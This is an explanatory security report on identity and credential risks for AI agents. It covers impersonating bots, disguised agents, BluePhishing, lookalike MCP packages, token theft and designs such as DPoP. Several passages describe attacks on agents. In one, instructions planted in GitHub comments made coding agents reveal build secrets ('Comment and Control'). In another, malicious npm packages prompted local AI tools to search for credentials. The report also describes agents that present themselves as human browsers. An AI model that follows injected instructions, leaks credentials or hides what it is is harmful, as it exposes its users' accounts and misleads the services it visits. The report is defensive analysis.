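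Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* resolves most of the conflict. Hackers could request a password reset on a protected account without the second factor, but they could not then take the account over, because logging in required it. An owner with two-factor authentication might have received alarming messages about a reset, or found that the old password no longer worked, without losing the account. This is the best-supported reading, because the attackers had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. It doesn't disprove every victim's claim, and Meta's count can't settle those claims either, at least if the company used the same definition nationally as in Nebraska, where it counted only users without two-factor authentication.

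Meta disabled the assistant on the day it found the problem, canceled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. Infosecurity Magazine also lists these steps, citing the letter to Maine. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed claims that takeovers continued after Meta announced a fix, and that the company had removed only a button.

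### Binding instructions to verified accounts

Meta planned to add a check before relaunching the tool, comparing each email address with the account's existing records before any reset begins. Nothing written in a chat can change the result. Abbas and Xu similarly propose that, for agents in general, the surrounding software should establish who the user is and give the result to the model as read-only data, which neither the user's messages nor the model's output can alter. The record of a person's role should include who issued it, how strong the proof was and when it expires. Hu also recommends attaching the verification status to each claim as structured data, so that the status doesn't depend on how a summary is worded.

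For the expense assistant, this would work as follows:

1. The chat platform delivers the approval together with the sender's account number.
2. The assistant's software looks up the number in the company directory.
3. If the number belongs to Tomas, the software passes the message to the model with his verified identity in a separate field. If it has no match, the software marks the sender as unknown.
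4. Before any money moves, Tomas confirms the amount on a page where he has signed in.

The impostor would fail at the second step, because the directory has no entry for the outside account. The last step provides proof that the conversation can't supply, and other sensitive changes need such proof too. For example, an agent's owner could use a passkey to appoint a new administrator, and an account holder could confirm a new recovery address with a code sent to the old one. Evidence can be checked in a similar way. Yao and colleagues recommend adding a receipt to the fact sheet only after a system has confirmed that the receipt exists.

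Telling the model who everyone is does not reliably make it follow the right person's instructions. In one test, Yang and colleagues added a list of authenticated users and their authority to the model's input, with rules for resolving conflicts between them. The rate of carrying out the right instructions rose by 7.3 percentage points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed no clear change for the other two models. The software should therefore use the verified identity to restrict what the agent can do, for example by withholding the mail tool whenever someone other than the owner is speaking. With that restriction, Ash could not have retrieved the 124 email records for a non-owner, however urgent the request sounded.

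### Shared channels, stolen accounts and recovery

Withholding tools is harder in a group chat. The software may know who sent each message, but the model reads them all together, and one person's words can influence what it does for another. Yang and colleagues had models guard confidential information while talking with simulated users who had different rights. Some users falsely claimed authorization or applied pressure. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, on a scale where 100 means no unauthorized disclosure. GPT-5.6-Sol's overall privacy score was 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for serving authorized users. Giving each person a separate session does not reliably fix the problem. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on four models with only one person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6, but the other three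 models' scores fell, with GPT-5.2's dropping from 100 to 68.1. All four models served authorized users better when nobody else was speaking.

Someone other than the owner may also control a verified account. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claimed to be their owner and warned that a thief had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected his claims. But they then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm that all was well and treated the reply as proof, even though a thief in control of that account would have given the same answer.

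The researcher also offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug objected that the sender controlled those methods and so would decide what counted as proof. The reasoning was sound, but it would also have shut out a real owner who had lost both accounts. To avoid that, the owner has to arrange another proof in advance, such as recovery codes, a second registered device or a colleague who can vouch for them in person.

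Many people never make such arrangements, but a recovery service still has to handle their requests. Selfies are one fallback, but MacRumors reported that some of the Instagram hackers used AI to get past a selfie check. Meta's planned comparison of email addresses should stop strangers from redirecting a reset, but it won't help an owner who can no longer open the old mailbox. That owner needs another way to recover the account, which an impostor can also try.

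## False agents, disguised agents and false tools

Programs can pose as other programs, and sometimes as people. A website has to work out what sent each request it receives. An AI office assistant that calls a tool or hands a job to another agent usually relies on a name and description that the other side wrote. Two of the four deceptions below target websites. The other two target agents and the people who approve or install the software those agents use.

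| Deception | Whom it deceives | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| A bot uses the name of a well-known agent | A website | Whether that agent's operator sent the request |
| A real agent presents itself as a person's browser | A website | Whether a person or a program is acting |
| An outsider's agent gains approval inside a company | The employee who approves it | Who controls the agent |
| A tool or another agent copies a trusted one | The person who installs it and the agent that calls it | Who published it |

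### Bots that use an agent's name

Web requests normally include a *user-agent string*, a line of text in which the sending program identifies itself. A browser gives its name and version, and an AI agent may give its product name. Any program can send any text there, so the string doesn't prove which program sent the request.

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from clients claiming to be a widely used consumer agent. All went to the sign-in page and returned errors. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes them to credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk. The figures come from the security company Cequence, which counted about two-thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries that week.

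The attackers may have chosen the name because websites that want business from shopping agents let those agents past their bot filters. But the attackers didn't behave like shopping agents. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% were reading pages or comparing products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Cequence therefore advises websites to judge visitors by their behavior during a session, and to save extra checks for payments and changes to account control.

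That advice would have worked at the marketplace, where the impostor was easy to recognize because all it did was fail to sign in. It might work less well against an impostor that also browses a few products. Cequence sells bot defense, so it benefits when websites stop trusting names and simpler filters. It also doesn't identify the marketplace or the agent, and data from one week at one site can't show how common such impersonation is.

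### Agents that look like a person's browser

Cequence found automated traffic presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser on a large telecom carrier's sites. The traffic appeared in September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The automated visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

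Browser version numbers are good evidence that the suspicious traffic was automated and centrally controlled. When an update came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. In the suspicious traffic, the new version's share rose from almost nothing to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Thousands of separate households are unlikely to update that fast, but one operator could update a fleet of browsers in the cloud. The evidence linking the traffic to the newly launched agent is weaker, since it depends mainly on the timing.

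Cequence scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. The customers had presumably asked for the help and supplied the sign-in codes themselves. But because the agent is disguised, if it orders the wrong phone, the carrier's records show a customer at a desktop browser, and neither side can easily prove who made the mistake.

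### Must an agent announce itself?

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been in court since November 2025 over Perplexity's browser, Comet. Comet has an optional assistant that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling.

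On March 9, 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

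Comet's design affected the result. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. An agent that runs in a cloud browser, as the one at the telecom carrier apparently did, might therefore get a different result.

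The ruling decided who enters Amazon's computers, at least for the injunction, but not whether the agent must disclose what it is. Amazon argues that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. A spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. Amazon also points out that its customers have agreed to its conditions of use.

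The opposing argument is that the customer is entitled to use the account and has chosen a tool to help. Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than a passive browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons, but it said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported. Civil liberties groups had also asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

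The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In an amended complaint filed on September 21, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had also just blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

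The dispute over Muse shows why disclosure is hard to separate from permission. An agent that announces itself is easier to block, so a store that refuses all agents gives them a reason to hide. The case for disclosure is strongest when a website uses it to choose safeguards, such as asking the customer to confirm a payment in person, and weaker when the website mainly wants to keep out a competitor. Either way, an announcement in the user-agent string would not be enough, because the marketplace's attackers could copy it.

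### How signed web requests work

*Web Bot Auth* is a method for proving which operator's agent sent a request. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, took it up in 2025. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, the IETF's general standard for signing web requests, published in 2024. The operator creates signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

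1. **Key publication.** The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website. The website's certificate ties the directory to the operator's domain name.
2. **Signing.** For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text, *B*. It contains the domain name of the website the agent is visiting, the location of the key directory, an identifier for the key, the times when the signature starts and expires, and a tag that marks its purpose. The software computes the signature *σ* = Sign(*k*private, *B*) and sends it with the request, along with a list of the parts it covers.
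3. **Verification.** The website, or a company that filters its traffic, obtains the public key and rebuilds the text from the request it received. If this rebuilt text is *B′*, the signature is valid when Verify(*k*public, *B′*, *σ*) succeeds. The verifier also checks the times and the tag.
4. **Decision.** The website applies its own rules for that operator, which may still mean refusing the request.

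A bot that copies the agent's name still can't produce the signature without the private key. It also can't reuse a signature from one store at another, because *B* contains the first store's domain name. Someone who captures a signed request might be able to resend it to the same store before it expires. To prevent this, the operator can put a different number in each request, and the store can reject any request whose number has already been used.

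A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key recently signed the covered parts of a request to this website. It doesn't identify the user or show that the user wanted the action; both require separate proof of delegation. The signature covers the contents of a submitted form only if the operator includes a fingerprint of them in *B*.

A valid signature also does not show that an agent's conduct is harmless. If someone gave a genuine agent a list of stolen passwords to try, every attempt could have a valid signature. An attacker could also register a new domain, publish a key there and sign valid requests under that name. Websites still need to decide which operators they trust and to monitor what signed agents do.

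Signatures could have exposed the attackers at the marketplace if the real agent's operator signed all its requests and the marketplace knew this. The marketplace could then have refused every unsigned request made under the agent's name, but the attackers could have returned under the name of an ordinary browser. At the telecom carrier, the agent didn't use any agent's name. The carrier couldn't treat a missing signature as suspicious, because people's browsers don't sign their requests this way.

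OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services, which filter traffic for many websites, added support for checking signatures the same year. But adoption was still incomplete in autumn 2026, when the agent at the carrier looked like a desktop browser and Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself. The two reports may concern the same product, since Cequence doesn't name the agent and Meta launched Muse that September. They therefore don't show how many agents remain unsigned.

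### Impostor agents with genuine identities

A company can also issue a genuine identity to an agent that an outsider controls. In November 2026, the security company Proofpoint demonstrated this with Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which manages AI agents' identities. Proofpoint called the technique "BluePhishing", after the system's *blueprints*. Microsoft describes a blueprint as a template that is used to create agent identities and determines how those agents authenticate.

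Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* ("250 agents in the cloud, all with someone else's rights"), describes an attack in which an outsider prepares a blueprint in their own Microsoft cloud account and sends an employee a link to approve it. The link opens Microsoft's real consent screen, so there is no fake page to notice and the attacker doesn't need a password. An ordinary employee can delegate only their own access, but an administrator can approve access for the whole organization.

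After approval, the company's system contains an entry for the outsider's blueprint. According to Proofpoint, Entra automatically gives that entry the right to create agent identities, and the company can't revoke this right separately. The outsider also needs some details about the company, but can learn them without breaking in. A single approval could allow as many as 250 agent identities.

The new agents can also inherit permissions that the blueprint requested in advance. In the experiment, Proofpoint used them to read information about the company's users and groups. The inherited user permissions did not appear in Entra's displays during the tests, so an administrator inspecting an agent might have underestimated what it could do.

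The consent screen authenticated the employee and recorded a real decision. But there was no reliable check on who controlled the blueprint, and no one made a separate decision about each agent created from it. A better password or a signed request would not have helped, because the attacker stole no credential and Microsoft's own system issued the agents' tokens.

Much of this risk is older than AI agents. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) notes that Microsoft's agent identities closely follow its model for ordinary applications and inherit many of the same opportunities for abuse. In June, Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) had described a related danger, that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach all of its agents in every organization that uses it. An attacker who gained control of an honest supplier's blueprint could therefore put all of the supplier's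 customers at risk, including any that had checked the supplier carefully.

eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes the attack as a demonstration, and Antipov reports no evidence that attackers have used it. Proofpoint, which sells security products for AI agents, informed Microsoft before publishing. Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, examine the permissions those blueprints request and monitor the logs for new agents. Restricting approval matters most because it applies before any agent exists. Microsoft planned to let ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which Antipov expects to give attackers more opportunities.

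### Lookalike tools and agent cards

False identities can also deceive agents. Postmark, an email delivery service, offers an MCP server that lets agents send mail through it. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a lookalike on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Someone with no connection to Postmark had published it under the name "postmark-mcp". Its first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the sixteenth added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address.

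An agent that used the package had little chance of noticing, because it called a tool with a familiar name, the email arrived, and the tool reported success. Postmark's service received a valid credential from a real customer. The check was missed earlier, when someone installed the package without confirming that Postmark had published it. Carefully reviewing the code then might have revealed nothing wrong, so a company also has to review updates or keep using a version it has already examined.

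A trustworthy directory can help with the first of these checks. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in 2025, ties a server's name to a domain or developer account that the publisher has proved it controls. An impostor therefore can't register a server under Postmark's domain, but could still register a similar name under their own domain. Being listed also doesn't show that a server's code is safe.

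Agents that work with other agents face a similar problem. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created, lets each agent publish an *agent card*, a file that lists its name, its skills and the address where it accepts work. If the assistant in the expense example chose agents only by the names and skills on their cards, an impostor could use a card to pose as the payments agent.

A2A supports signed cards, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the signature protects only the card's integrity, and that the protocol leaves identity and authorization to other systems. The signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The assistant also needs to confirm that this key belongs to the company's finance department, which it can't do from the card alone. The company could keep its own list of approved agents and their keys, and have the assistant's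 software refuse all other agents. The software also needs to check that the program at the listed address holds the expected key, since an impostor can copy a genuine card in full.

### One agent that appears as several reviewers

Even a genuine agent can make one party look like several. Suppose the expense company requires two reviewers for every payment above €1,000 and allows agents to review. The operator starts two copies of one review agent with the same API key, and one signs its approval "Reviewer A" while the other signs "Reviewer B". A payment system that counts names or messages records two approvals, although both came from one configuration under one operator's control. The same error can inflate a vote among agents or a set of product reviews.

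In a *Sybil attack*, one party deliberately creates many identities to gain influence. Agents can also multiply by accident, for example when a busy system starts extra copies to handle the load. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once, and conclude that enforcing an instance's uniqueness requires binding it to hardware. A hardware-bound key stays inside a chip, so a copy of the agent on another machine can't use it. Two copies on the same machine might still share the key, unless the system also controls which process can sign with it.

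Counting keys instead of names would correctly show one reviewer here, because both approvals used the same key. But if the operator later gives each copy its own workload identity, the payment system will again count two reviewers. It will correctly identify two running processes, but they will share a model and instructions, and will probably make the same mistakes. The 250 identities in BluePhishing wouldn't be independent reviewers either, since a single outsider would control them all.

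A rule that requires two reviewers therefore has to specify how they must differ. To guard against a dishonest operator, the payment system should trace each approval to the person or organization responsible and count each one only once. Guarding against a shared error requires reviewers that work differently, such as a person and an agent. Two agents from different operators may not be enough, because both operators may have chosen the same model.

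## Credentials that are stolen, leaked or shared

Two review agents that share an API key look like one client to a service that identifies clients by their keys, and a thief with a copy of the key would look like the same client. The safety of an API key or bearer token therefore depends on how many copies exist and who can read them.

### How a credential reaches the wrong holder

An agent's tools need keys, which people usually put in a configuration file or an *environment variable*, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Neither place hides the key from other software on the machine. On most computers, any program a user runs can read that user's files, and a program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts. A coding agent that runs a project's test script may therefore give the script all of the agent's keys.

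One key also tends to exist in many copies. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data that a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 collected from 6,943 machines. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, identified 33,185 different secrets in that data, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and tool caches. More than half of the machines were build runners, which automatically test and package software, rather than personal computers.

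Credentials also end up in ordinary text. Someone who pastes a key into a chat so that an assistant can fix a broken connection may leave it in the conversation history, the agent's stored memory and the provider's logs. GitGuardian found that 28% of the leaks it recorded inside companies in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, often because a colleague needed access quickly during an outage. In early 2026, it also found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, the agent software from the "Agents of Chaos" study. One of them gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

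When many agents share a key, a leak from one of them exposes everything the key gives access to, and no one can tell from the service's log which agent leaked it. Revoking the key stops every agent that uses it until someone installs a replacement. According to GitGuardian, many teams leave a leaked credential in place because they fear breaking whatever depends on it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked.

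A token can also work at a service it was never meant for. Suppose the expense assistant sends a token to a travel-booking tool, and the company's payment service trusts the same authorization server. If the payment service checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired, the travel tool's operator can use the token there to impersonate the assistant.

### How many credentials are exposed

In October 2025, the security company Astrix published *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey of 5,205 open-source repositories. It estimated that 88% of MCP servers need credentials. About 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived strings that give a program access to a user's account. Only 8.5% use OAuth. Of the servers that take API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

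These estimates come from a language model's reading of each project's README file, which explains how to install and use the software. Skverer did not check the code. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers. For 26.4% of servers, the model found a mention of credentials but couldn't identify the type. The static-key share would be about 79% if all of these used static keys. Even if they all used OAuth, its share would be about 35%, well below the 53% identified as using static keys, so static keys would still be more common, at least for late 2025.

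MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but developers of MCP servers can't always use it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that some of the services their tools connect to don't offer OAuth, so users have to supply a long-term key.

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than a year earlier. Most of them have no known connection to agents. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, which are more relevant here, and 2,117 of these worked when it tested them. More may be usable, because many types of secret can't be tested automatically. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often show users how to put a key directly into a file they may later publish.

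Coding agents also write some of the code that leaks secrets. GitGuardian found that code changes co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at twice the general rate in 2025. But their monthly rate fell from 31 secrets per 1,000 changes in August to 13 in December, about the same as for changes written by people alone.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk with potential customers. It connects to a company's other systems, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens for these connections in Drift's cloud environment.

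Between March and June 2025, someone had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded material from its repositories, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop said Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud keys. The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email connection to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's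 active Salesforce tokens.

A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Only 22 companies had confirmed an impact when The Hacker News (2025) reported on the investigation in September, but that count leaves out any company that didn't know it was affected or didn't come forward.

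The intruder used genuine tokens, which did not show Salesforce whether Drift or a thief had sent them. The intruder did not need to deceive the chat assistant, and Larsen and colleagues do not attribute the theft to a flaw in Salesforce itself. Some of the connections came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic starts, but a bearer token works from there as well as from Drift's own servers.

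The theft spread so far because one company had access to so many others. GitGuardian found a similar concentration of access at Smithery, which lists and hosts MCP servers. A flaw in Smithery's build process exposed a token that gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to thousands of customers' keys. GitGuardian publicly reported this as a vulnerability, not a theft.

### The Nx packages

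Nx is a tool for building software that is installed about six million times a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that the project's GitHub workflow for checking the titles of proposed code changes could run part of a title as a command. The workflow also had permission to change the project. The attackers used it to reach the token that Nx used to publish its releases.

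Npm accepted the token without checking that the new versions came from Nx's normal release process. These versions lacked the signed record of origin that genuine releases carried, but npm didn't require one. The malicious versions remained available for four hours.

The packages searched the machines that installed them for credentials and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) reports 2,349 different credentials from 1,079 developer machines. But its more detailed analysis gives 1,079 as the number of repositories that contained at least one secret, so the number of machines is less certain. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

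Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them. Of these, 11,168 worked, roughly ten times as many as in the first leak.

The malicious packages also prompted AI tools on the victims' machines, such as Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. Of the 366 machines where they tried this, only 95 produced the requested file. Some tools explicitly refused because the request looked like credential theft. But the packages also searched common file locations and environment variables with ordinary code, which a refusal could not stop.

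### "Comment and Control"

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a demonstration in which coding agents revealed the secrets of the build systems they ran in. Guan worked on it with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that the method, which Guan named "Comment and Control", worked on products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

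All three agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests code. They read proposed changes and comments, which strangers can write, in an environment that also held keys. When the researchers put instructions into this text, the agents ran commands, found credentials and revealed them through GitHub, for example in a review or a log. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically when new text arrived, but a person had to assign the task to GitHub's Copilot.

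Each agent first acted as a confused deputy for whoever had written the text. Once a key appeared in a comment or log, this was also a wrong-holder failure, because anyone who could read the key could use it from another computer, even after the agent had stopped. The demonstration doesn't show how many projects were exposed or whether criminals used the method, so its extent can't be compared with the counts from Drift and Nx.

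All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards. Google added protective instructions to its agent's prompt, and Anthropic, which rated the problem critical, disallowed one tool. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the architecture. Guan objected that Google's agent still had the same tools and that Anthropic's still had broader access to tools than a security review needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the companies had published a security advisory, so people with older versions might not know they were at risk.

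### Limiting when and where a token works

A thief can use a copied token until it expires or someone revokes it. The time available is therefore:

min(*t*expiry, *t*revocation) − *t*copied

A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. A static key does not expire, so its owner has to notice the leak and revoke it. GitGuardian's retest shows that this can take years.

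One-hour GitHub tokens would have expired before the Nx attackers returned two days later to open private repositories, but they would not have prevented the first uploads, which happened as soon as the malicious code ran. Attacks this fast may become a larger problem, since Jadhav (2026), in *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, reports that attackers now use agents to steal credentials. Short-lived access tokens also give little protection if a thief obtains the refresh token and whatever else the client needs to renew them. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both access and refresh tokens.

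A token can also name the service it is for, called its *audience*. The client specifies the service when it requests the token, the authorization server writes that service's name into the token, and the service rejects any token that names a different one. MCP's authorization rules require this check. They also forbid a server from passing a token it receives to another service, so the server needs a separate token for each service it calls.

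The expense assistant's token for the travel tool would then name that tool, and the payment service would refuse it. Audience restriction depends on every service making this check, and it doesn't stop a thief from using a token at the service it was issued for. The intruder used the stolen Drift tokens at Salesforce, the service they were meant for.

### Workload identity

A program that uses short-lived tokens may still keep a long-lived secret to request them. Workload identity can remove the need for that secret. The platform running the program, such as a cloud provider or a build service, signs a statement that identifies the program. The program then presents this statement to another service or exchanges it for a token.

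Nx's maintainers adopted this method after the attack, through an npm feature called trusted publishing:

1. The maintainers tell npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish Nx.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed, short-lived statement with the names of the repository and the workflow.
3. Npm checks the signature and the names, and then allows the workflow to publish.

The project no longer has to store a publishing token, so an attacker can't copy one and use it later from elsewhere. But trusted publishing alone might not have prevented the Nx attack. The attackers ran their own script inside the project's publishing workflow, where it might have been able to use GitHub's statement to publish directly. Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with a second factor, which protects against a workflow that has a genuine identity but runs the wrong code.

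Ganesan notes that workload identity systems, which are better suited to cloud servers, fit developers' laptops poorly and make no provision for a human approver. A coding agent on a laptop usually starts under the developer's own account, often without a separate platform that could verify its identity.

### Mutual TLS and DPoP

Sender-constrained tokens also limit theft, because the client must prove that it holds a particular private key. One standard method is mutual TLS, which Campbell, Bradley and colleagues define for OAuth in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. TLS is the encryption that protects web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too. The authorization server ties the token to the client's certificate, and the service checks that the connection uses the same certificate.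 This works well between centrally managed servers but can be awkward for desktop applications, which would each need a certificate.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, put the proof into each request instead of the connection. For the expense assistant, DPoP would work as follows:

1. **Key creation.** The assistant's software creates a private key, *k*private, and a matching public key, *k*public.
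2. **Token request.** The software asks for a payment token and signs the request with the private key. The authorization server issues a token, *T*, that contains a fingerprint of the public key, *j* = Hash(*k*public).
3. **Payment request.** The software writes a short proof, *P*, with the type of request, the payment service's address, the time, a unique identifier and Hash(*T*). It computes *σ* = Sign(*k*private, *P*) and sends the token, the proof, the signature and the public key.
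4. **Verification.** The payment service checks that Verify(*k*public, *P*, *σ*) succeeds and that Hash(*k*public) = *j*. It also checks that the proof is recent and matches both this request and this token. It can keep a list of identifiers to detect a proof that someone sends twice.

The contractor found the payment token in an error log, and WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) names logs as one place where bearer tokens leak. With DPoP, the contractor would also need a proof signed with the client's private key to use the token.

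| What the contractor sends | What the payment service finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | No proof | Refused |
| The token and a proof signed with the contractor's own key | A valid signature, but the wrong key fingerprint | Refused |
| The token and an old proof from the log | A proof that has expired | Refused |
| The token and a fresh proof that the service has not yet received | A match on every check | Accepted |

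In the last case, the contractor has to intercept a proof and use it within a short time, for the same type of request at the same address. But the proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, so the contractor could change the amount or the recipient. The payment service could make this harder by requiring each proof to contain a random value it recently issued. That would also stop someone who briefly controls the assistant from making it sign future-dated proofs to use later.

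WorkOS calls the theft of such tokens a "non-event" in the title of its guide. That is fair if only the token leaks, as it did here. But DPoP doesn't require the client to keep its private key in secure hardware. If the key is in a file next to the token, malicious software like the Nx packages can copy both. DPoP might not have stopped the Drift intruder either, if Drift's cloud environment had also held the keys. Services also have to adopt DPoP, and Ganesan notes that MCP's authorization still issues bearer tokens by default.

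### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, is meant to keep private keys out of reach of both the agent and other programs on the machine. The design has not been fully implemented, and Ganesan reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security.

Ganesan's design is modeled on the passkey, which a person uses to sign in to a website. A passkey works only at the website it was made for, and the browser identifies the website, so a convincing fake page can't obtain a usable signature. In Ganesan's design, the software that launches the agent identifies the service by reading its address from the live connection, and the language model can't substitute another address. If a message leads the agent to a fake payment site, the agent has no key for that site.

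For the payments agent, the procedure would be:

1. The authenticator, a separate program outside the agent's control, creates a key in the machine's security chip for this agent and the payment service.
2. A person uses a passkey to sign a *mandate*. It lists the actions the agent may take, when its authority ends and which actions need fresh approval.
3. When the agent requests a payment, the authenticator compares the request with the mandate. If the payment needs approval, the authenticator sends its details to the person's phone. The approval covers that payment only.
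4. The authenticator signs the request. The payment service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, and then issues a short-lived DPoP token.

Every signature also includes a counter that must increase. If the payment service receives a number that is not higher than the last, it treats this as a sign of cloning and revokes the key. The authenticator records the requests it refuses as well as those it signs. The agent can't write these records, so an investigator would not have to rely on the agent's own account.

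Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked both the Nx packages' credential theft and "Comment and Control", because there would have been no usable secrets on the disk or in the agent's environment. These predictions are based on incident reports and assume that the services involved had adopted the design. If a service had not, the authenticator could obtain an ordinary token through an intermediary and hide it from the model, but it might still be a bearer token.

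On a laptop, a security chip can prevent the signing key from being copied, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator would instead check whether it had launched the program, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check. Ganesan excludes such attackers from the threat model.

### When the attacker controls the agent

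An attacker who misleads an agent can get a request signed with a key that no one can copy. In the earlier example of the hotel bill with an instruction to pay a different account, the assistant might pass the new account number to the payments agent. The payment service is the right one, the mandate allows payments of this size, and the authenticator signs with the correct key. DPoP confirms that the request came from the key's rightful holder, and the money goes to the attacker, who never had the key or the token.

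Ganesan acknowledges that someone who controls what an agent reads can misuse any service the mandate permits. Under this design, that attacker would still be more restricted than someone with a stolen bearer token. The attacker has to act through the agent, within the mandate's limits, and loses access when the agent stops or someone revokes its key. The contractor with the copied bearer token could send payments from home without the agent until the token expired or the company noticed.

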